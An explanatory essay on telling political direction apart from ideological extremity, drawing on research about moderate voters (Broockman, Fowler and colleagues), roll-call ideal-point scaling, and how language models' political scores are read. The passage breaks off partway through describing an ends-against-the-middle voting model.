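# Political direction and ideological extremity in language-model text

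## What a political score records: direction, distance and consistency

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers mostly measure its politics with methods from political science. They ask the model a list of political questions, turn each answer into a number, and combine the numbers into a score on a line from left to right. These studies often find that models are moderate or slightly left of centre. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report and then dispute this finding in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*.

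A political score has a direction, which is the side of the midpoint it falls on, and a distance from that midpoint. Models called "moderate" because they score near the middle can differ in how they answer. One may give mild answers to nearly every question. Another may answer far to the left on health care and far to the right on policing, so that the answers cancel in the average. A third may answer without regard to the question. The average alone cannot distinguish these cases.

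A model's "position" describes only its behaviour. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" to mean the regular pattern in a model's answers when a prompt gives it a role, such as that of a voter, and they do not claim that the model believes anything. Political scientists treat legislators in much the same way, because the public record shows their votes but not their convictions.

### Direction, extremity and consistency

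Each answer to a survey item (a question or statement) can be scored on a scale centred at zero, with the left negative and the right positive. Direction, or lean, is the sign of the score, so −2 leans left and +2 leans right. Extremity is the distance from zero, so −2 and +2 are equally extreme. Psychologists divide attitudes in general the same way; Fowlie (2020), in *A Subjective Measure of Attitude Extremity*, describes them as varying in both valence (for or against) and extremity. Consistency is how regularly a whole set of answers falls on the same side.

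Political scientists have often mistaken consistency for extremity. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, imagines a legislator with fairly mild conservative positions on two issues, and a voter with an extreme liberal position on one and an extreme conservative position on the other. An index that counts only which side each answer falls on gives the legislator the most conservative score possible and puts the voter exactly in the middle. Anyone who reads that index as a measure of extremity will wrongly call the legislator an extremist and the voter a moderate.

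Broockman's own survey allowed finer answers by offering seven concrete policies on each of twelve issues. Point 4 was a moderate policy, usually the status quo, and points 3 and 5 were the typical Democratic and Republican positions. Points 1 and 2 were policies that very few Democratic members of Congress support, and points 6 and 7 were to the right of most Republican politicians. On the typical issue, about 30 per cent of respondents chose point 1 or 2, so these policies were more common among citizens than among elected Democrats.

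A position is strongly partisan if it is at or beyond that of the average strong Democrat or strong Republican. Calling a position radical makes the stronger claim that it lies far outside what most of a named population accepts. Broockman's leftmost policies look radical compared with the positions of Congress, but much less so compared with those of the public.

### Tone, certainty and extremism

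Extremity in this sense refers to what a position proposes and has no fixed link to how heated the wording is. For example, a text can recommend abolishing private property in calm language or demand a slightly larger bus subsidy in angry language.

Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, found that people can judge where a view lies politically separately from how they feel about it. They showed 508 Americans a sample of political statements and asked them where each one lay between liberal and conservative, how much they agreed with it, and how it made them feel. Agreement and feeling almost always moved together. Respondents' own politics hardly affected where they placed a statement, and on average people who disliked it put it at about the same point as people who liked it. Individual placements still had a typical spread of about 20 points on a 100-point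 slider.

The same survey also shows how easily a scale can mix distance with other things. Its slider ran from −50 to +50, with "somewhat" liberal or conservative at about 16 points from the centre, "very" at 32 and "extremely" at 48. The instructions asked respondents to save the ends for truly extreme views, such as an inclination towards drastic action or violence, or for highly emotional or zealous states of mind. A respondent who calmly held a view far from the centre and rejected violence therefore had a reason to avoid the ends.

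Certainty is also separate from distance, since two people with equally extreme views can differ in how sure they are, and a person can be quite certain that present policy is about right. Questionnaires that score strength of agreement as distance mix the two. In Sabin-Miller and colleagues' policy measure, emphatic agreement that the government should spend more helping poor people counts as about 48 points to the left, although the statement drew broad but moderate agreement across the political spectrum. Some respondents also favor the ends of a scale whatever the question says, the kind of habit survey researchers call a response style. Eleven of the study's 508 respondents used the endpoints more than half the time when they judged statements and parties, and heavy users of the endpoints appeared across the political range.

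Extremism is a different subject from ideological extremity. The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) covers the promotion of an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy the fundamental rights of others. It also covers aims to overturn or replace liberal parliamentary democracy, as The Conversation's *Michael Gove's extremism definition* reports in a critical article. The definition does not mention distance on a left-right scale. The philosopher Quassim Cassam separates extreme ideologies from extreme methods, chiefly violence, and argues that extremism is fundamentally a mindset. In *Extremism is a state of mind* (2021), he points out that the ideology of the 9/11 hijacker Mohammed Atta is hard to place between left and right, and that the German officers who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb were not extremists. *Toward Academic Consensus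 Definitions of Radicalism and Extremism*, a research note in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, finds the lines between radicalism, extremism and mainstream politics unclear. Still, a respondent who wants a 95 per cent top tax rate and intends to get it by winning elections is far from the centre on taxes but is not an extremist under the British definition.

### Which centre?

The easiest place to measure distance from is the midpoint of the scale, but its position depends on the choices of the people who wrote the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) says there is no reason to assume that the zero point of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, marks the average opinion of today's public.

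Much of the research on language models uses the term "political bias". In statistics, a bias is the gap between an estimate and the true value. Aldahoul and colleagues object that political neutrality has no clear definition, so it cannot serve as the true value, which leaves "bias" undefined as well.

The median of a named population can at least be checked. It is the position of the middle person when the population is lined up from left to right. Aldahoul and colleagues set 0 at the average strong Democrat and 1 at the average strong Republican, which puts the median American voter near 0.30. On this scale, a model at 0.50 would be halfway between the two partisan averages but clearly to the right of the median voter, while a model at 0.30 would match the median voter but fall on the Democratic side of the midpoint. Either model could be called centrist, so a distance from the centre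 means little unless the centre is specified.

### The measures

The symbol x stands for a respondent's answers, one number per item on a scale centred at zero, and mean(x) is their average. Vertical bars denote absolute value.

- The mean, mean(x), keeps its sign and so gives the direction of the average.
- The mean folded after averaging, |mean(x)|, is the distance of that average from the centre.
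- The mean folded before averaging, mean(|x|), drops the sign on every item first. It gives the average distance of the answers themselves.
- The variance, mean((x − mean(x))²), is the average squared gap between each answer and the respondent's own mean. It is zero if all the answers are the same and grows as they scatter.
- The distance from a population median, mean(|x − M|), replaces zero with M, the population's median answer on each item.

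Folding scores (taking their absolute values) before averaging can give a very different result from folding afterwards. If someone answers −3 on one item and +3 on another, averaging first gives 0, while folding first gives 3. The value of |mean(x)| never exceeds mean(|x|), and the two are equal only if no answers fall on opposite sides. The difference between them measures how much the answers cancel out, and equals twice the absolute total on the weaker side divided by the number of items.

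Variance is easier to misread because it measures scatter around the respondent's own average, not around the centre of the scale. A respondent who answers −3 to every item is as far left as the scale allows but has a variance of zero.

A short identity connects direction, distance and scatter. Write m for mean(x) and multiply out the square in the variance:

variance = mean(x²) − 2m × mean(x) + m² = mean(x²) − m²

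The last step holds because mean(x) is m. Rearranging gives:

mean(x²) = mean(x)² + variance

The mean of the squared answers measures total distance from the centre, with an answer of 3 adding nine times as much as an answer of 1. This total is the sum of the squared mean, which measures shared direction, and the variance, which measures scatter around the mean. A respondent who always answers −3 and one who alternates between −3 and +3 both have a total of 9, but the first respondent's total is all direction and the second's is all scatter.

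Because the scale has limits, a respondent whose average lies near one end has little room for scatter, which complicates comparisons between centrists and partisans. *A Political Spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2026), a later draft of the slider study, finds that people who place themselves in the middle tend to vary more across thirteen issues than people toward the ends, though the most conservative respondents varied about as much as those in the middle. The scale's limits would produce some of this pattern by themselves, so the researchers simulated respondents affected only by those limits. The simulated pattern was weaker than the real one. People in the sample who placed themselves in the middle more often had mixed views than strictly centrist ones.

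### Three respondents with the same average

Subtracting 4 from each score on Broockman's seven-point scale gives a range of −3 to +3, with the moderate policy at zero. Three hypothetical respondents answer questions on health care, guns, immigration and taxes. The first gives mild answers, the second gives strong answers in opposite directions that cancel out, and the third answers at random.

| Respondent | Answers | Mean | Folded after averaging | Folded before averaging | Variance |
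|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0, −1, +1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cancelling | −3, +3, −3, +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Random | +2, −3, 0, +1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

All three respondents have a mean of zero, and folding the mean (taking its absolute value) still gives zero. Folding each answer before averaging separates the mild respondent, who never goes beyond a party's usual position, from the cancelling one, who goes further than almost any elected politician on every issue. Because the mean is zero, the variance here equals mean(x²) and ranks the three in the same order.

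Random answering is harder to detect, because a folded mean of 1.5 could just as well come from a person with real and varied opinions. A longer questionnaire does not help if one looks only at the average. On this scale, the average of four random answers is typically about one point from zero, and the average of 46 is about 0.3 from it, so a random respondent looks more centrist as questions are added. It does help to ask the questions again with the wording or the order of the options changed. The mild and cancelling respondents should answer consistently, and the random one will not. Debevc and colleagues similarly warn that a language model's result near the centre may reflect moderate answers, answers that cancel out, or a model that barely responds to the content of the questions.

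### When the only answers are yes and no

Many political surveys, and nearly all voting records, allow just two answers. Researchers then code the conservative answer as +1 and the liberal answer as −1. Every x² is now 1, so mean(x²) is 1 for everybody, and the identity shrinks to:

variance = 1 − mean(x)²

When every answer is scored +1 or −1, the variance adds no information to |mean(x)|, because each can be calculated from the other. The mean of |x| is always 1, so it can't be used to measure how extreme the answers are. A reluctant yes counts as much as a fervent one, and a yes to a small reform counts as much as a yes to a revolution.

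*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the loss with the minimum wage. A person with middle-of-the-road views may oppose raising the federal minimum to $20 an hour, which counts as conservative, and also oppose cutting it to $5, which counts as liberal. The two answers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the highest possible. On yes/no questions, the cancelling respondent in the table would get the same mean and variance, and someone who was not paying attention often would too.

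These limits apply to one of the main figures on language models. Aldahoul and colleagues coded answers to 46 policy questions as +1 or −1 and computed a variance for each of 41 models and for the respondents to a large American survey. The models averaged 0.60. With this coding, the variance is 1 minus the square of the mean, so a variance of 0.60 puts the mean about 0.63 from zero. That distance equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of answers on the more common side. A model at the average variance therefore gives about 82 per cent of its answers on one side, or about 38 of the 46. Strong partisans, at 0.61, have almost the same split, while the median voter, at 0.79, splits about 73 to 27.

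The typical model was about as one-sided on these questions as a committed partisan. The figure of 0.60 does not show which side the model favoured, because squaring removes the sign. It also does not show how strong any answer was, because 82 per cent mild liberal answers and 82 per cent radical ones produce the same variance. To measure strength, a researcher needs graded answers, questions whose proposals range from timid to drastic, or a comparison with a known group on each issue.

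A political score near the middle can reflect centrist views or strong views that offset each other. This problem arose with American voters long before language models, and political scientists still disagree over which explanation fits most voters who score as moderates. The same ambiguity applies to a legislator's voting record, a quiz result and a chatbot's essay.

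## Voters who score as moderates

Most Americans give a mix of liberal and conservative answers to survey questions about policy, so many of them score near the middle of a left-right scale. These voters may hold centrist views, have no real views, or hold strong views that offset each other, such as wanting both much higher taxes on the rich and much harsher immigration laws. Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about how many voters belong in each group, and researchers now face the same question about language models.

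Fowler and colleagues note that in a large 2020 election survey, about 23 per cent of respondents called their ideology moderate or middle of the road, and another 17 per cent said they had not thought much about it. Any of the three kinds of voter could give either answer, so these answers don't show which kind a respondent is.

### The uncle and the congressperson

Broockman uses an imaginary uncle to explain offsetting views. The uncle wants the government to nationalise health care, a very liberal position, and to jail gay people, a very conservative one. His representative in Congress is a Republican just right of centre. The representative supports civil unions but opposes gay marriage, and would help poor people buy health insurance but opposes Obamacare, the 2010 health-care law.

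On a scale from −3 to +3, the uncle scores −3 on health care and +3 on gay rights, while the congressperson scores +1 on both. The uncle's average is 0 and the congressperson's is +1, so the uncle looks more moderate. Averaging each answer's distance from 0 reverses the order, because the uncle's average distance is 3 and the congressperson's is 1.

Broockman argues that voters' ideology scores, which average positions across issues, generally measure how consistently a voter takes one side, not how moderate the voter's views are. A middling score does not show which issues a person agrees with each side on, or how far the person would go on any of them.

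### Twelve issues, counted two ways

To find out how common such voters are, Broockman ran two national surveys on twelve issues, including guns, taxes, immigration, abortion and contraception. The surveys used the seven-point scales of concrete policies described in the previous section, whose outer points included a maximum income and a ban on selling birth control pills. Research assistants checked the scales by placing all 100 sitting US senators on them. Broockman put the same questions to a group of state legislators in April 2013.

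Averaging each person's answers first gives the familiar picture. Most citizens end up close to point 4, the moderate policy, and the legislators form two clusters to the left and right of it. The picture changes if one instead counts the answers on each issue and then averages across the issues:

| Position on the typical issue | Public | State legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Left of most Democratic politicians (points 1–2) | 27% | 22% |
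| Typical Democratic position (3) | 19% | 26% |
| Moderate policy (4) | 18% | 17% |
| Typical Republican position (5) | 19% | 22% |
| Right of most Republican politicians (6–7) | 18% | 14% |

About 45 per cent of the public's answers lie outside the two parties' usual positions, compared with about 36 per cent of the legislators' answers. With the moderate policy scored as zero, the average answer works out to about 1.5 points from the middle for the public and 1.3 for the legislators. The difference is small, and the two groups chose the moderate policy about equally often, but the legislators no longer look extreme compared with a centrist public.

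The totals also hide large differences between issues. On taxes, 43 per cent of the public chose one of the two leftmost policies, while on immigration 42 per cent chose one of the two rightmost.

Careless answers could produce similar results. Someone who ticked boxes at random would pick one of the four outer policies 57 per cent of the time and still average near the middle. Broockman therefore asked 515 people the same questions again about two months later. The correlation between a person's two answers on the same issue averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Between answers on different issues, it averaged only 0.13. If every answer reflected only one underlying ideology plus random error, the two figures should have been about equal. Many respondents evidently had lasting views on particular issues that their views on other issues did not predict.

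Some of the answers were still random. About two in five would have to be random to explain the whole gap between 45 and 36 per cent, assuming everyone else in the public answered exactly as the legislators did.

Broockman also checked whether a conventional ideology score can identify the people who choose the outer policies. The same respondents answered 21 standard yes/no questions, and Broockman scored their answers with item response theory, a statistical method that places people and questions on a common line. People in the middle of that line chose the outer policies at least as often as people at the ends. A graph of outer choices against ideology scores therefore lacked the V shape that would appear if extreme scores went with extreme policies.

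People who knew more about politics had more extreme ideology scores but chose the outer positions on individual issues less often. Broockman's explanation is that well-informed people learn their party's position on each issue and tend to adopt it, which makes their views consistent and keeps them within the usual range. Guessing by less informed people might also explain part of the pattern.

The comparison with legislators is the weakest part of the evidence. The legislators volunteered by responding to an email, and they described their public positions, which may differ from their private ones. Broockman writes that it is too soon to overturn the conventional view based on one sample and one unusual set of questions.

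### Representing people with mixed views

If middling scores mostly come from mixed views, voters who score as moderates may not want a moderate representative. Ahler and Broockman (2018), in *The Delegate Paradox*, illustrate this with Adam Schiff, then a Democratic congressman from California. They examined how the five survey respondents at the ideological middle of his district felt about five bills, including the economic stimulus and Obamacare. Each respondent supported three or four. Schiff voted for all five bills, which made him look more extreme than any of the respondents, even though each bill had majority support among them.

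A hypothetical moderate who voted against the stimulus would be closer to these constituents on the ideology scale, at an average distance of 0.08 instead of 0.28, but would agree with them less often on the actual bills.

Ahler and Broockman worked out how each House member would have voted if they had followed their district's majority on every bill. These hypothetical members were also polarised, though less so than the real ones, and the gap was larger among Republicans. In a series of experiments, even voters who scored as moderates usually preferred a candidate who shared their views on particular issues to one who only had a similar overall score.

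This research gives good reason to doubt that a middling score shows what a voter wants, but much less reason to think the voter wants anything extreme. Yes/no answers about bills don't measure how extreme an opinion is, so a constituent who supported the stimulus and opposed the energy bill might have had mild opinions about both.

### The case that most of them are centrists

Fowler and colleagues offer the strongest case on the other side. They analysed the answers of 285,485 people to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey, between 2010 and 2018. Their method sorts respondents into three types:

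- Downsians, named after the economist Anthony Downs, have views that a single left-right line describes well. They may be liberal, conservative or in between.
- Conversians, named after the political scientist Philip Converse, have real views that the line describes badly.
- Inattentive respondents answer as if they were tossing a coin.

In the Niskanen Center's *Moderate voters matter* (2023), a podcast interview, Fowler explains the idea behind the sorting with questions about the minimum wage. Suppose a survey asks separately about raising it to $9, to $12 and to $15. Someone who wants $15 will presumably also accept $12. People with coherent views say yes up to some amount and no to everything above it, and the point where they switch shows how far they would go. Only four of the eight possible combinations of answers fit this pattern. A person who says yes to $9, no to $12 and yes to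 $15 doesn't fit it, and is probably not paying attention.

Surveys rarely ask several questions about the same issue, so Fowler and colleagues build their ideological scale from questions about different issues. They estimate the order of the questions on this scale from patterns in all the respondents' answers. A centrist on the scale gives whichever answer is widely popular, which is liberal on some questions and conservative on others.

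Extending the ladder in this way adds an assumption. Wanting a $15 minimum wage logically implies accepting $12. To link assault weapons and abortion, the model relies on the fact that certain answers to the two questions often go together, since a person's answer to one doesn't logically imply an answer to the other.

For each type, the model gives the probability that person i answers yes to question j:

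- Downsian: Λ(βⱼ(xᵢ − αⱼ))
- Conversian: λⱼ
- Inattentive: 1/2

In the Downsian formula, xᵢ is the person's position on the line and αⱼ is the position at which someone is equally likely to say yes or no. βⱼ measures how sharply the question divides people along the line, and Λ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. In the Conversian formula, λⱼ is the share of all Conversians who say yes to question j.

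A pattern of answers can help distinguish a centrist from someone who answers at random. For example, a centrist might say yes to a $9 minimum wage with probability 0.95, to $12 with probability 0.5 and to $15 with probability 0.05. The centrist would then answer "yes, yes, no" with probability 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.45. Someone tossing a coin would give each possible pattern with probability 0.125, so "yes, yes, no" is evidence that the respondent is the centrist. The centrist would answer "no, no, yes" with probability of only about 0.001, so that pattern is strong evidence that the respondent is tossing a coin.

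Each person's position is unknown in advance, so the actual model averages over all the positions on the line. It then compares the three types, giving more weight to the more common ones in the sample. The method needs at least 20 questions per person to work reliably, so Fowler and colleagues could not apply it to Broockman's twelve questions.

Fowler and colleagues estimate that 72.8 per cent of respondents are Downsian, 20.7 per cent Conversian and 6.5 per cent inattentive. The last figure is far below the two in five answers that would have to be random to explain away Broockman's gap, although the two surveys asked different kinds of questions. They conclude that most people who give mixed answers are "genuine spatial centrists".

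The 72.8 per cent includes committed liberals and conservatives, whose views the line describes almost by definition. The probabilities are much closer near the middle of the scale, where the average probability of being Downsian is above one half at most positions and that of being Conversian is just under one half. When the researchers later compare groups of voters, they define moderates as the middle third of the Downsians, about a quarter of all respondents.

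They also checked whether these moderates behave like centrists, using a 2010 survey that asked both about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to $15. Downsians with middling scores were the most likely to reject both ideas. The few inattentive respondents were about equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers, including the incoherent one of supporting both. Rejecting both is fairly direct evidence of a middle position, because the two questions bracket a person's view on a single issue. The bracket is wide, however, since someone who rejects both might want a minimum wage of $3 or of $14.

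Fowler and colleagues ran a further check with questions they had not used to sort respondents. They called an answer extreme if fewer than 35 per cent of respondents gave it. Downsian moderates gave extreme answers much less often than liberals or conservatives did, which produced the V that Broockman had not found. Inattentive respondents gave them most often, as one would expect, since someone answering at random picks the unpopular answer half the time. Fowler and colleagues suggest that Broockman's graph was flat because it mixed inattentive respondents with the real moderates.

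The explanation is plausible, but the two studies use "extreme" in different senses. An answer that a third of the country gives is unpopular without being radical. Because the questions were yes/no, someone who gave the popular answer to every one could still hold views that go far beyond what the questions proposed.

### A line competing with a point

As a group, the Conversians in these surveys had a recognisable set of opinions, conservative on abortion and liberal on wages. In the surveys from 2016 to 2018, 93 per cent of them gave the conservative answer on using Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for abortions, but only 19 per cent did so on raising the minimum wage.

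Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *"Moderates"*, argue that the method makes such a shared profile inevitable. The Conversian formula contains no term for the individual, so every Conversian has the same probability of saying yes to a given question, and the category can describe only one mix of views. A person who is liberal on abortion and conservative on wages fits the left-right line as badly as the Conversians do but does not match their profile. The model still assigns this person to one of the three groups, and the closest is usually the Downsians.

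Broockman and Lauderdale describe each voter as a point in a space of opinions. The model classifies the voter by whether that point lies closest to a line (the Downsians), one movable point (the Conversians) or one fixed point (the inattentive). A line passes near far more of the space than a point does, so they call the large number of Downsians "a feature of geometry, not politics".

They first demonstrated this with 2,500 simulated voters who had separate views on two kinds of issue, such as economic and social. Voters who were liberal on one kind and conservative on the other occupied two opposite corners of the graph. The model classified voters in one corner as Conversian and those in the other as Downsian, although the line described both groups equally badly. The voters misclassified as Downsian had mixed views, so their nearest point on the line was close to its middle and the model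 counted them as moderates. When Broockman and Lauderdale plotted the real surveys the same way, the Conversians again clustered on one side, while people with the opposite mix were typically classified as Downsians.

The main simulation is larger, with five questions on each of 15 policy areas. It has three groups of 5,000 people. In the first group, a person's views in each area are unrelated to their views in the others. In the second, a general ideology accounts for half of the variation in views, and in the third it accounts for all of it. The three groups hold equally moderate positions, with a third of the views in each group falling in the middle third of opinion on the issue.

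| Simulated group | Classified as Downsian | Classified as Downsian moderates |
|---|---|---|
| No general ideology | 75% | 44% |
| Some ideology | 88% | 24% |
| Ideology only | 94% | 18% |

The method classified three-quarters of the people with no general ideology as Downsians. They were also about twice as likely as the others to be classified as moderates, even though their positions on the issues were no milder. The method was supposed to distinguish mixed views from centrist ones, but it classified these mixed views as centrist.

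In another test, Broockman and Lauderdale generated artificial surveys in which a single statistical process produced all the respondents and only the correlations between questions matched the real data. The model estimated about the same proportion of Downsians as in the real surveys, so it could produce an estimate of 73 per cent even if there were no separate types of voter.

Fowler and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional version of their model, which allows a voter to be, for example, liberal on economics and conservative on social questions. The share of Conversians fell, and they took this as a sign that public opinion is more orderly than their main result implies. Broockman and Lauderdale drew the opposite conclusion, because the second dimension turns the line into a plane, which covers even more of the space, while the Conversians are still confined to a point.

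The simulations are convincing about the method but do not show how real voters think, because Broockman and Lauderdale chose the simulated opinions themselves. They conclude only that it "remains in doubt" whether voters who express mixed views can be assumed to support centrist policies. Some of those voters may support them.

Their reply also cites several studies that find far less ideology among voters than the 73 per cent. One estimates that left-right ideology accounts for only about a quarter of the stable differences in people's opinions. These studies measure how well a left-right line organises a person's views, not how mild the views are. Someone with an unusual mix of mild opinions would fit the line badly but still be a moderate in the ordinary sense. For evidence on mildness, the reply relies mainly on Broockman's finding that about 18 per cent of people choose the moderate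 policy on a typical issue.

Fowler and colleagues do not appear to have published a rejoinder.

### What self-described moderates ask for

Morris (2026), in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation*, reports a study in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to say in their own words what their ideal political party would argue for or believe in. A language model then sorted the replies into five groups. Among all respondents, 30 per cent fell into a left group and 25 per cent into a right one. Another 21 per cent mainly wanted affordable living costs, 17 per cent were hostile to the political system, and 7 per cent asked for a moderate party. Among people who called themselves moderates, only 8 per cent wanted a moderate party.

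Morris found a similar pattern in an earlier, smaller study, and a reader reproduced it with different data and a different language model. The result makes it hard to treat "moderate" as a political programme that these voters share, but it is weak evidence about how far their positions are from the centre. A person who wants cheaper groceries may hold centrist views on every issue in Broockman's survey, and few people with centrist views would think of moderation as something a party should fight for.

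The open answers provide some support for the idea that many moderates have no particular ideology. An essay in a Boston Review forum in early 2026 argues that respondents who appear moderate often score at the midpoint because their answers contain no ideological content. Converse made a similar argument in the 1960s. People without an ideology may still care a great deal about prices or corruption, so they are not necessarily answering at random.

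Outside the Beltway's *On the "Moderates" in the "Middle"* quotes Morris's summary of survey data collected by Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which fewer than 10 per cent of respondents took consistent ideological positions across five randomly chosen issues. This rules out an electorate made up mostly of committed liberals and conservatives. It can't distinguish the three kinds of moderate, because a centrist, the uncle and a guesser would all tend to be inconsistent. Someone choosing between two sides at random would pick the same side on all five issues only about 6 per cent of the time.

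Experiments with candidates show more directly what voters want on particular issues. In *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?*, 6,000 people chose between imaginary presidential candidates with randomly assigned policies. Candidates who moved towards the other party gained votes on issues where their own party's position was unpopular, but gained nothing or lost votes where it had majority support. Each move won over some voters and drove away others. If voters had wanted the midpoint on every issue, they would have rewarded the moves more evenly.

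The commentator Matthew Yglesias, who wants parties to moderate, agrees with Broockman that most moderates hold a mix of left and right views and are not centrists on every issue. Also writing in Boston Review, he disputes the political lesson, arguing that a whole party would gain far more from moderating than a single candidate does.

### What would settle the dispute

In *Conversation with Authors*, an interview for APSR, the journal that published *Moderates*, Fowler says that the vast majority of Americans fall between the typical Democrat and the typical Republican in Congress, both on average and issue by issue. Broockman's table puts nearly half of the public's answers outside that range. This is an empirical disagreement, but researchers cannot settle it with average scores, because most people would have middling scores under either claim.

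Yes/no questions on different issues cannot by themselves show that a person is moderate, however many are asked. Broockman and Lauderdale point out that a single answer can never mark a person as moderate, because it shows only which side of a cutoff the person is on. Researchers who infer moderation from many answers have to assume that one left-right line connects the issues, which is the assumption in dispute.

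Pollsters make the problem worse by preferring questions that split the public roughly in half. Fowler says in the Niskanen Center interview that pollsters often consider a question bad if 85 per cent of people give the liberal answer, although such lopsided questions would help distinguish extreme liberals from moderate ones.

A question with graded policy options removes the need for the assumption. If the options range from abolishing the minimum wage to raising it to $25, with several amounts in between, the answer shows how far the person would go. A centrist will choose an option between the parties' positions on both wages and immigration, while a person with offsetting views will choose an outer option on each, one on the left and one on the right. Several yes/no questions about the same issue, as in Fowler's ladder, also show how far a person would go.

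Graded answers alone still can't separate the person with offsetting views from the one with no views, since random choices also fall on the outer options. That requires asking the same people again. Broockman and Lauderdale split each answer into three parts:

answer = βⱼ(xᵢ − αⱼ) + νᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

The first part is the answer predicted by the person's general ideology. The second, νᵢⱼ, is the person's lasting departure from that prediction on issue j, such as a conservative's steady support for abortion rights. The third, εᵢⱼₜ, changes from one survey to the next and includes guesses and slips. In a single survey, the second and third parts are indistinguishable, so a real opinion that departs from the prediction looks the same as a mistake. With repeated surveys, researchers can estimate the lasting part separately.

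Fowler's side would need to show that people with middling scores choose policies between the parties' positions on most issues, and choose them again months later. Broockman's side would need to show that these people keep choosing the same extreme policies, some on the left and some on the right. If their answers change without any pattern, neither side is right about them, and many apparent moderates have no settled opinions.

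Both sides already have some suitable evidence. Broockman's data include graded answers from 515 people who took the survey twice, but they cover only twelve issues, too few to classify individuals with much confidence. Fowler wants surveys to ask open questions, such as what the minimum wage should be, and says in the APSR interview that a study that did so found almost everybody's views fell between those of the two parties' leaders.

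The two results may differ because the questions had different formats. Broockman's respondents saw four policies outside the parties' usual range and three within it, which could make the outer policies seem more normal. An open question about a dollar amount lists no options, but it works only for issues that are naturally expressed as a number. Asking the same people both kinds of question, on many issues and more than once, would show how much the format matters. Broockman and Lauderdale consider a survey on that scale feasible, though no existing dataset is broad enough.

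## Voting records that place radicals and language models in the middle

Surveys can measure how far someone would go on an issue, but a legislator's record consists almost entirely of yes and no votes. Political scientists therefore place members of Congress on a left-right line by looking at who votes with whom. This method, called ideal-point scaling, has put some of the most left-wing House members among their party's moderates. Researchers have since used it to describe language models as moderate too.

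### How votes become positions

The method starts from a table with a row for each legislator and a column for each vote. It gives each legislator a position on a line, called the ideal point, which represents the policy that person would most like, and it gives each vote a dividing point. A computer searches for the positions that make the actual votes most probable, so members who usually vote together end up close together. The best-known version is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in the 1980s. On its main scale, liberals have negative scores and conservatives have positive ones.

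A simple theory of voting lies behind the method. Suppose a bill would move policy from q, the status quo, to b, a point further left. A member at position x votes yes if the bill is closer to x than the status quo is:

(x − b)² < (x − q)²

Multiplying out and cancelling x² leaves x < (q + b)/2. Everyone to the left of the midpoint between the bill and the status quo should vote yes, and everyone to the right should vote no. If the status quo is at +1 and the bill at −1, the dividing point is 0. A radical at −3 is 2 points from the bill and 4 from the status quo, so the radical should support the bill, as should a mild liberal at −1.

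Real votes don't split this neatly, so the standard models replace the sharp dividing point with an S-shaped curve, the same one Fowler and colleagues used for their Downsian voters. Support for a bill then either rises or falls along the whole line, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. It makes sense for a school exam, where a better student is always more likely to give the right answer, but Lei and Rodriguez (2026) warn that it can be too restrictive in political science. NOMINATE allows small departures from it.

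### When both ends vote no

The assumption that support for a bill changes in only one direction from left to right fails when members compare the bill with what they want rather than with the law it would replace. In early 2019 the House voted on a bill to avoid another partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it contained no money for a border wall, and some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut funding for migrant detention enough. Support was highest in the middle and fell on both sides. A method based on this assumption has to treat the left-wing no votes as noise or as a sign of conservatism.

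Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, entered the House in 2019 supporting reparations for slavery and the abolition of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, gives her −0.33 and ranks her 29th from the left among the 58 new House Democrats with a score. Her score placed her among the most conservative members of the whole party.

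Her score depends on a few protest votes. On one spending bill she was the only Democrat to vote no, and only ten Republicans voted yes. Even with her placed in the middle of her party, NOMINATE gave that vote less than a 2 per cent chance.

An invented example shows why such votes have so much influence. Suppose a member casts a protest vote that has a probability of 0.001 if she is on the far left and 0.02 if she is in the middle of the party. That vote favours the middle by a factor of 20. Suppose she also casts 100 ordinary party-line votes, each with a probability of 0.999 from the far left and 0.99 from the middle. Together they favour the far left by a factor of about 2.5, so the one protest vote outweighs them.

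The same reasoning works well for Susan Collins, a Republican senator who breaks with her party because she is a moderate. Oddly, it also moves a left-wing Democrat who votes with the Republicans in protest much further towards the centre when she does so alone than when many others join her. Voteview explains that when many left-wing Democrats vote with the Republicans, the vote does not divide liberals from conservatives very well, so NOMINATE gives it little weight.

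Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib at first ranked among the three most liberal new Democrats. Then they, Ocasio-Cortez and Ayanna Pressley were the only Democrats to vote with all but three Republicans against an emergency border-funding bill. In *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, Lewis attributes their move towards the centre to such votes. He expected them to move back to the left as the House held more votes in which all the progressives opposed everyone else. But in scores that include votes from the end of that Congress, Omar and Tlaib are slightly to the right of Ocasio-Cortez.

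### A model that lets the ends agree

In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) tried to correct the error with a model borrowed from psychology. The model gives each bill a location on the line and assumes that members are most likely to support bills near their own position. Their introductory example is a survey statement that current enforcement of immigration law is fine. People who agree are probably moderates, while people who disagree may want either more deportations or fewer.

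The model therefore starts with four possible responses, although the record shows only yes or no. Let d be the member's position minus the bill's location. With the settings that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use in one illustration, the four responses have these weights:

- No, because the bill is too far right: 1
- Yes, from a position on the bill's left: e^(d+1)
- Yes, from a position on the bill's right: e^(2d+1)
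- No, because the bill is too far left: e^(3d)

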